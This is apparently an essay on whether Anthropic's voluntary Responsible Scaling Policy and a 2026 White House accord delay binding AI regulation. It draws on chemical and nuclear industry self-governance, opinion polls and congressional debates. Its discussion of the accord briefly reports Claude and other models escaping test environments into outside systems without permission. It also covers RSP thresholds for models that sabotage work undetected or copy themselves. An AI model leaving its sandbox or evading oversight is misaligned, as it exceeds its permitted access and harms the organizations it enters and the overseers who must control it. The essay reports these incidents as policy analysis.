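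The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. A pact among AI companies could face the same problem.

Although Responsible Care was an industry-wide program, it did not prevent a law on catastrophic accidents, the danger that had done most to discredit the industry. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), the association was developing the program at about the same time as Congress was debating amendments to the Clean Air Act. Congress went on to require companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident might happen, and write and carry out a plan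 to prevent one.

It is harder to tell whether the program weakened the law. Congress's requirements had much in common with Responsible Care, perhaps because legislators settled for what the industry had offered, or because both had learned the same lessons from the same accidents. The timing doesn't settle the question either. In separate work, Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Legislators are especially likely to regulate those industries anyway, so a code could delay or weaken a law and still appear shortly before it.

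King and Lenox mainly studied whether members became cleaner. They compared members with non-members among about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions reports that facilities had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Larger firms, better-known firms, and firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made firms improve faster.

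They argue that a program like this can create a "smoke screen". Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. A shared code makes serious and careless companies look alike, and gives the careless ones some protection if anything goes wrong. The AI companies' safety frameworks could have the same effect.

Companies can use membership in a voluntary program to hide poor performance only while outsiders cannot measure what members do. King and Lenox could measure it because a disclosure law covered members and non-members alike. A transparency law could help in the same way with AI if it required companies to report results that outsiders could compare. Requiring companies only to publish a policy would do little to provide that information.

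The industry later tightened the program. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry responded to the research by saying a new management system had replaced the old codes and a mandatory security program now included third-party verification. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Neither cause depends on membership in the program, so the improvement is consistent with the finding that members did no better than nonmembers.

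King and Lenox measured routine emissions because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. Their study is the best evidence on Responsible Care, but it cannot show whether the program made another Bhopal less likely. For frontier AI, it is not even clear what the equivalent of routine emissions would be, since a model's everyday mistakes may reveal little about whether it could help somebody build a biological weapon.

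### Nuclear operators and their regulator

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Like the chemical companies, they were responding to an accident that threatened the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox contrast INPO with Responsible Care, which did not require outsiders to check or enforce companies' compliance. By the time they wrote, INPO had twice revealed its assessments to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then carry out its own inspection. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

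Although there were only two disclosures, an operator that ignored the institute's criticism knew that the commission might hear of it and close the plant. The institute could therefore put pressure on its members, though it could not close plants itself. Responsible Care had no comparable threat behind it.

INPO is weak evidence for premise 2 because the federal government already licensed reactors when the institute began, so the institute supplemented binding rules and could not replace them. It might have persuaded the commission to write fewer new rules, which would still forestall regulation, but on a smaller scale than critics fear in AI. The case is also better evidence of how self-governance can be enforced than of how much it achieves, since King and Lenox did not measure the institute's effect on safety.

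Frontier AI has some of the same conditions. The Frontier Model Forum already brings the large developers together, and federal officials showed in June 2026 that they could force models offline after another company warned about them. But no federal statute requires a license for a frontier model or sets the grounds for shutting one down. A developer therefore cannot predict what would happen if an industry body reported it, and might reasonably refuse to give such a body damaging information.

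Competition makes the nuclear industry's arrangement harder for AI companies to copy. In INPO's early years, most American utilities each sold power in their own territory, so they lost little by sharing what they knew about safety. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and sharing a safety method may reveal something about how a company builds its models.

### Public opinion on AI rules

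No published experiment appears to have varied what AI companies promise and then measured support for regulating them. In the closest study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and operated either nationally or internationally.

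People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that favored innovation. They chose government-run proposals only roughly three points more often than company-run ones. If the two effects add up, people would on average prefer a safety scheme run by companies to an innovation scheme run by government. This gives some support to the critics' argument, because a company with a good reputation for safety offers the public what it cares about most. Even the less popular features, including control by firms, received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

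Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government, but Brazilians slightly preferred the companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The preference for government was clear for policing and warfare but not for the workplace, and the experiment did not cover catastrophic risks from frontier models. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favored government authority more strongly than others. This is mildly reassuring, because officials tend to resemble this group more than the public as a whole.

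American polls that ask directly find much larger majorities. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and people tend to answer direct questions by stating a principle, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg made them trade one feature against another. Americans' preferences still ran in the same direction under both methods.

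The institute's poll also suggests that people will accept a milder measure in place of a drastic one. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when respondents could choose standards instead. Only 6% wanted to allow data centers with no AI rules, so most of those who dropped the ban still wanted some rules. To test premise 2, a poll would have to offer the companies' own standards as the alternative to a law and measure whether support for the law fell similarly.

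Anthropic's reputation would probably limit any such effect among the general public. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, during Anthropic's dispute with the government over the safety of a new model. Only 9% thought that companies proposed AI rules primarily to protect the public. Verasight's commentary on the survey, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, reports that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe. People this skeptical are unlikely to stop supporting a law because Anthropic has published a safety policy.

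Evidence on whether trust in companies weakens support for regulation is mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the AI industry were less likely to support either mild or strong regulation in most of its statistical models, though the result depended on whether the model included perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Even a consistent link would not show that trust reduces support for regulation, because people who dislike regulation may be more inclined to trust companies.

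Most American voters say they want binding rules on AI, yet Congress has not passed safety requirements for frontier models. Voters reassured by Anthropic are therefore unlikely to explain the lack of a law. Voters may want a law but not care enough to change their vote over it, though that could change quickly. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where preferences about regulation have been very sensitive to prominent events. Without such an event, legislators can more easily ignore what voters tell pollsters. If Anthropic has weakened the pressure for binding rules so far, it has more likely affected what officials and organized campaigners have done than what voters want.

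## Whether policymakers have used company commitments as a reason not to legislate

Politicians who decline to regulate usually have to explain why, in a speech, a veto message or a floor debate. If premise 1 is true, some of those explanations should mention what companies have already promised, and at least a few should mention Anthropic. This test is limited because a senator can lose interest in a bill without saying so, and stated reasons are not always the real ones. It yields little evidence for the critics from 2023 and 2024. They have better evidence from September 2026, when the Speaker of the House answered a question about regulation by describing what the companies had promised to do.

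### Promises and laws in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Anthropic. One was to have their models tested for dangerous capabilities before release. Anthropic published its RSP two months later, so the RSP cannot have prompted the commitments. Biden presented them as a step toward regulation and said that managing the risks would require new laws and oversight. In October the Executive Office of the President issued the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. It mostly instructed government agencies, but it also required developers to report safety test results for their most powerful models.

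Trump repealed that order on the first day of his second term, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *AI founders cheer as Trump calls for industry to self-police* (2026). The companies' promises therefore outlasted the one binding rule that had come after them. The rule ended because it depended on a president's signature and the next president disagreed with it, not because of the promises.

In October 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that his government would not rush to regulate AI, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. His position was close to the opposite of premise 1, since he declined to legislate while also saying that companies should not be left to mark their own homework. He set up a public institute to test their models.

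His government came closer to the critics' account in February 2024, when it said in its response to a consultation on AI policy that it would consider legislation only if it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. This made confidence in the companies an explicit test of whether to legislate, but Anthropic's conduct alone could not have met that test because it applied to all the relevant companies.

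Anthropic's example mattered more at the AI summit in Seoul that May. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These commitments recognizably made the RSP's approach an industry norm. The British government had helped organize the summit, so if such promises reassure politicians, British politicians should have been among the most reassured. Within weeks, however, the Labour Party was campaigning on a promise of binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election in July but then put off the bill. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay to a wish to stay in step with the Trump administration, not to satisfaction with the companies' conduct since Seoul.

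Critics might also point to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, in September 2024. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it was not based on enough evidence about what AI systems can do. He agreed that the state needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. In his veto message, he cited work by federal and state agencies but not the companies' voluntary commitments, and he did not name Anthropic. He also worried that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, as critics say the RSP does.

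### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, two years to the day after Newsom's veto, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for all AI.) The fullest account is by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text runs to 308 words and calls for four layers of checks on companies that train and deploy frontier models:

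1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
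4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Another line said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had earlier promised to.

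Nobody can penalize a company for breaking the accord. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no enforcement mechanism among the announcements, and Trump himself described the commitments as "morally binding". He suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that an administration task force adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force can call the companies to meetings, but the accord gave it no sanction to use against them.

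Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Based on the companies' recent record alone, an official would have had more reason to regulate them in September 2026 than in 2023.

Trump, by contrast, told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." When one of them asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." This is the belief described in premise 1, applied to the whole industry by the official with the most power to act on it. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also said there had been widespread agreement on self-regulation at the meeting, and that the Justice Department and the FBI already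 provided regulation automatically. He also gave reporters a more practical reason for self-regulation, saying that the models are very complex and outsiders would find it hard to "get into" them.

House Speaker Mike Johnson's remarks are stronger evidence for the critics, because he could have put a bill to a vote. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson promised after the meeting that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel". He did not commit to any legislation or say what a future law should contain. Instead, he praised a "statement of principles" from the industry, with its "robust internal controls" and layers of review.

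The signatories and the administration disagreed about what the accord was for. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu read Sacks as declaring the job done. Amodei also said that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". These were mild remarks for someone who had spent the month calling for the industry to slow down. Even Zuckerberg, who had played down fears of runaway AI, called the accord "a start".

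### The bill that failed the same day

Earlier that Tuesday, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible". Leading companies already voluntarily did some of what it would have required. Anthropic had published safety plans for three years, and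 developers could already choose to give the government early access to models. The largest change would have been a public body that could set standards and enforce them.

Cruz objected that the bill would put too much authority in the hands of the board and the Commerce Department, and preferred a role for "independent judges". Cruz also argued that a federal standard should deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", that the United States was in an economic and ideological race with China, and that Congress should not legislate hastily or behind closed doors. Cruz was, in addition, already working on a separate bill about catastrophic risk with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. None of these reasons referred to the accord or to anything else that companies had promised. The White House did not release the accord's text until later that day, but Cruz could have cited the companies'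 earlier commitments and did not.

The bill's supporters talked about company conduct more than Cruz did. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily regulate themselves when they could maximize their share price. Schatz evidently saw self-regulation as the alternative to the bill. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, cited both the incidents that AI firms had disclosed and the steps that some of them had taken in response to argue for the bill. Kim's argument is a small example of the effect that Anthropic's defenders predict, in which legislators use a company's safeguards and its candor about failures to argue for a law.

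Republicans were divided on self-regulation. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri published an article that day calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina wanted to bring the industry together and "figure out what sort of self-imposed regs they think they can operate within", perhaps with some form of certification. Tillis saw this as a way to start the legislative process, so he wasn't using company commitments as a reason not to legislate. But his approach shows how company practice could limit what the law requires, because a senator who starts by asking what rules companies would accept is unlikely to end up requiring much more.

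### Whether the accord replaced anything

The critics' argument holds only if officials' praise for self-policing weakened or delayed a binding rule, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did in this case.

Trump opposed regulating AI before the accord existed, so companies didn't need to talk him into that position. He had repealed Biden's order, and on the morning of the lunch he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The accord may have given him something to announce after weeks of alarming news, but without it he would probably have announced something else or nothing.

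Congress was also already deadlocked. The main effort was bipartisan talks in the Senate. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. But Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had reported a few days earlier that they disagreed over how far to go. Around the same time, some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's own warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington".

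A Republican bill fared no better than Warner's. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* that Senator John Kennedy had sought unanimous consent for an AI Emergency Button Act and failed to get it. Early on September 29, hours before the executives' lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

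Speaker Johnson gave other reasons for inaction, telling reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI and that consensus was "elusive". He could have made both points even if the six companies had signed nothing.

The accord therefore fits the critics' argument less well than it fits Thomas Lyon's account, in which voluntary programs follow the defeat of something stronger. Duball similarly calls the accord a stopgap while Trump opposes legislation and Congress remains at an impasse. In Lyon's example, however, Clinton had wanted the energy tax that was defeated. Trump arranged the 2026 accord and was himself a large part of the resistance to legislation, so nobody in the White House was likely to treat the accord as second best.

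Lyon also thought that such programs give companies more reason to fight the next bill, so his account only partly clears the accord. The accord also came close to the industry-wide membership that made voluntary programs most effective in the experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz. All the best-known American frontier developers signed, along with the company that supplies most of their chips. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch but did not sign. With participation this wide, opponents of regulation do not have to explain away a prominent holdout.

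Supporters of light regulation saw promise in the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it for the Cato Institute as a path toward a self-regulation standard, but left some questions open. An Associated Press report in the Tribune Chronicle described investors and founders in San Francisco as cheerful about the government's hands-off approach, which suggests they did not expect the accord to lead quickly to legislation. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the same reporters that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

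### How much of this was due to Anthropic

None of the officials quoted that day named Anthropic as a reason to trust the industry. Trump praised the executives as a group, and Johnson spoke of principles offered "on behalf of the industry". Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", meaning a hate figure for Trump's supporters, and federal officials had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June. If the administration believed that AI companies could govern themselves, admiration for Anthropic was not the reason.

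Premise 1 therefore fails in its simplest form, because officials did not generalize from approval of Anthropic to trust in its rivals. In September 2026 they seem to have started from a general trust in American business, or a wish not to slow it down, and extended that trust to Anthropic despite their quarrels with the company.

Amodei's signature may still have been very useful to the administration, for reasons largely unrelated to Anthropic's safety record. Basu reports that Trump presented the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself, and spoke of "a lot of commonality" among the leaders. Huang said that developers were "moving together as one". Neither statement would have been believable if the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down had refused to sign, because the other five signatures came from companies that mostly wanted to press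 ahead. Amodei's signature let the administration say that developers who were worried about safety had agreed to the same plan as those who were confident.

Anthropic was not the only source of the accord's credibility. Altman and Musk had also called that month for development to wait until safety measures could catch up, and their companies signed too. It is also unclear whether a refusal by Anthropic would have produced a law, since Cruz's objections, the stalled talks and Trump's opposition would all have been the same on September 30. If Amodei had refused, Warner and Schatz could have quoted him as a visible dissenter, but Anthropic would have lost some influence over the standards that the signatories had agreed to write. He could also have signed and said prominently that the accord was no reason to delay legislation. Calling it "a start" implied this, but Johnson and Sacks could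 ignore the implication.

### What followed

Warner promised to keep pushing the bill but did not expect Congress to return until after the November 3 elections, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The companies acted as though the matter was still open after the accord. Three days after the signing, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

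According to Roll Call, the public was already growing more skeptical of AI on the day of the signing. In November, the party that had relied on self-policing lost to the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress, giving Trump an opposition Congress for the last two years of the term (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the result. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

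Hashim is probably nearer the truth. Voters can call many issues a major factor in a choice they would have made anyway, and the exit poll combined AI with data centers, which people oppose because of electricity bills and land use as well as the technology itself. Of the 41 local ballot measures on data centers that Gage counts, 40 went against the industry, but a vote against a data center does not show whether voters think Anthropic should need a license to train a model.

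The campaign money is better evidence about organized groups, whose demand for rules matters more to premise 2 than the average voter's. By Gage's count, political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups that wanted more safety or were hostile to the industry and $27.9 million from groups that wanted less regulation. All 11 candidates targeted by two of the committees hostile to the industry lost. Some would probably have lost anyway in such a lopsided year, but politicians tend to notice results like these without adjusting for the national swing. The side that wanted regulation outspent its opponents five weeks after the most comprehensive set of commitments so far, whereas the economic model predicts that voluntary commitments persuade campaigners to spend their money elsewhere. However, much of that money must have been raised or pledged before September,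 so it shows that years of company promises had not demobilized these groups but is weaker evidence about the accord's effect.

Nothing in this evidence suggests that demand for rules fell. Demand might have risen faster without the accord, but nobody made that comparison. Legislation fell short of demand in autumn 2026 for reasons that were in place before the executives arrived.

The accord became slightly more substantial after the election. On December 3 the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post also covered the meeting in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to set up its internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by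 company boards have January deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is still no penalty for missing a deadline. But outsiders can now check whether the companies are complying, for example by asking each one in the new year who its auditor is.

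These deadlines could make the accord more of an obstacle to legislation in 2027 than it was in 2026. In September no bill was close to passing, so the accord had little to forestall. From January, Congress will have a majority more inclined to regulate, and Hashim considers strong AI legislation much more likely than it was. But Hashim's early projection gave Democrats only up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Bringing a bill to a vote in the Senate usually takes 60 senators, and both numbers are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, stresses that Trump keeps that veto.

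A president would need a reason to veto a popular safety bill, and a handful of undecided Republican senators would need one to vote against it. If the companies had hired their auditors on time, that would be a much better reason than a page of promises was. It would also give Congress working arrangements that it could write into law, as the accord allows. Whether the audits are used to block a law or to write one may depend on what the signatories tell Congress when a bill arrives, and on whether Amodei is willing to contradict the administration publicly and say that the audits he agreed to are not enough.

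## What Anthropic's voluntary commitments bind it to

A senator who votes against a safety bill in 2027 because the companies have hired auditors will be relying on promises the companies can change. According to Premise 3, such promises do not deliver what binding rules would. The RSP is a demanding test of that premise because it is far more detailed than the White House accord and because Anthropic has had more than three years to show how it treats the policy when it is hard to keep.

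### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). For example, a model whose knowledge of biology could help someone make a weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

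Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels, where this promise was strictest, largely blank. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped the danger would be obvious by the time models reached those levels, and that governments would help with safeguards no company could manage alone.

A footnote also contained an escape clause, and GovAI traces how it widened. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. With several companies close together at the frontier, that condition would not have been hard to meet.

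Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed what the company did, even though no court would enforce it. To comply with the policy's ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and switched them on in May 2025. A voluntary promise can affect a company in this way because staff plan around it and executives don't want the embarrassment of breaking it.

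Anthropic loosened several requirements as they came due. In its notes on the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It revised the policy to extend the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. Under the same revision, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

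Some of Anthropic's reasons for these changes were good. For example, rushing evaluations probably did make them worse. Rost objects that the quality of the reasons made no difference, because no outside body could contest the May 2025 revision or demand an explanation for it.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause. It also separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarizes the two lists as of version 3.4.

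| If AI systems can... | Anthropic plans to... | It says every frontier developer should... |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that misuse or theft of its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the threat | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against state-level thieves |
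| Sabotage important work without being noticed | Report on its models' behavior, its monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage that leads to catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log its internal development, test alignment and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that states, insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause catastrophe |

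The right-hand column lists the measures that Anthropic says would keep catastrophic risk low. The company previously presented some of these measures as its own commitments, but now says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a model that can automate AI research, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic judges for itself whether either situation applies, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. Neither covers the case that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and some of them are careless. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it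 to pausing.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more information. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models and explains why it is continuing. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that are "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by completing an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic set the target, which was to do at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program combined, and also judged whether the system had met it.

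Later revisions strengthened some checks and weakened others. In April the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how Anthropic is run, demand an outside review of any Risk Report. Until July, all regular-clearance staff were guaranteed a fully unredacted report; the company then reduced that guarantee to at least 200 employees. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and nobody outside the company has a veto. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

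### Whether the reasons were good enough

Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while careless developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company had also expected its thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments to act. But the evidence on biological weapons stayed in Karnofsky's "grey zone", partly because more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory trial ended.

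GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, began with a "rather negative" view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They thought the old policy had given Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They preferred an honest statement that the company would not stop alone to a promise that it would probably find a way out of.

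But they also thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible alarm, whereas a company that reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead would not get the same reaction. They worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the added transparency. They also suggested promises Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases its most capable models. These suggestions are a good test of Anthropic's reasoning, because fear of falling behind explains why a company will not promise to stop, but not why it will not promise a minimum number of safety staff.

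Critics reply that a promise does not constrain a company that revises it when it becomes hard to keep. The timing partly supports them. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain publicly how it had made the risk of misaligned behavior acceptable. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. In Anthropic's defense, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did much of the required work anyway.

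A larger test came in the autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its public share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

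People generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed thieves at roughly this level of capability. Anthropic had not expected to achieve that in time, so it would have had to pause, use the escape clause or rewrite the policy under pressure. The comparison is inexact because the definition of the threshold has changed several times, but Anthropic dropped the promise to pause less than nine months before it might have mattered. Anthropic can fairly answer that it foresaw the problem and said so in February, which was more honest than waiting. For a legislator the result is the same, because the promise was no longer in force when the threshold was reached.

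Then, at the end of November, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed the public release and limited its own employees' use of the model while it improved its safeguards. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. The postponement counts against critics who think that a company will never accept a costly delay unless it has promised to. But six weeks is short compared with the years that protection against state-backed theft might take, and Amodei alone announced the test for ending the delay, which depends on whether "we are not satisfied" with the progress by January.

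### Keeping the promises that remain

ASL-3 is the firmest commitment left in the RSP, and Anthropic failed to apply it fully for eleven months. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the company's classifiers did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback from May 2025, when it first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find a dangerous exchange without going back to the raw transcripts.

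Anthropic later used one of its models to search those transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 from neither. The harm may therefore have been small. But the policy in force at the time allowed weaker filters for trusted users only if access controls and monitoring took their place, and using poorly vetted contractors with no logging does not seem to have met that standard.

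The public knows about this failure because Anthropic disclosed it in a Risk Report, which is a point in favor of version 3.0. The disclosure also shows how much outsiders depend on the company to find its own mistakes. In one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude even reviews the assessment of misalignment risk.

The best comparison across companies is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which divided eight commitments made to the Biden administration into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. It scored 16 companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

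The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested their models for all the listed risks and had arranged to share non-public information with the government. Anthropic's score is slightly inflated, because four of its 24 points were for labeling artificial audio and images, which Claude did not produce.

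The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit only the 17% figure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three. The next weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at about 34%.

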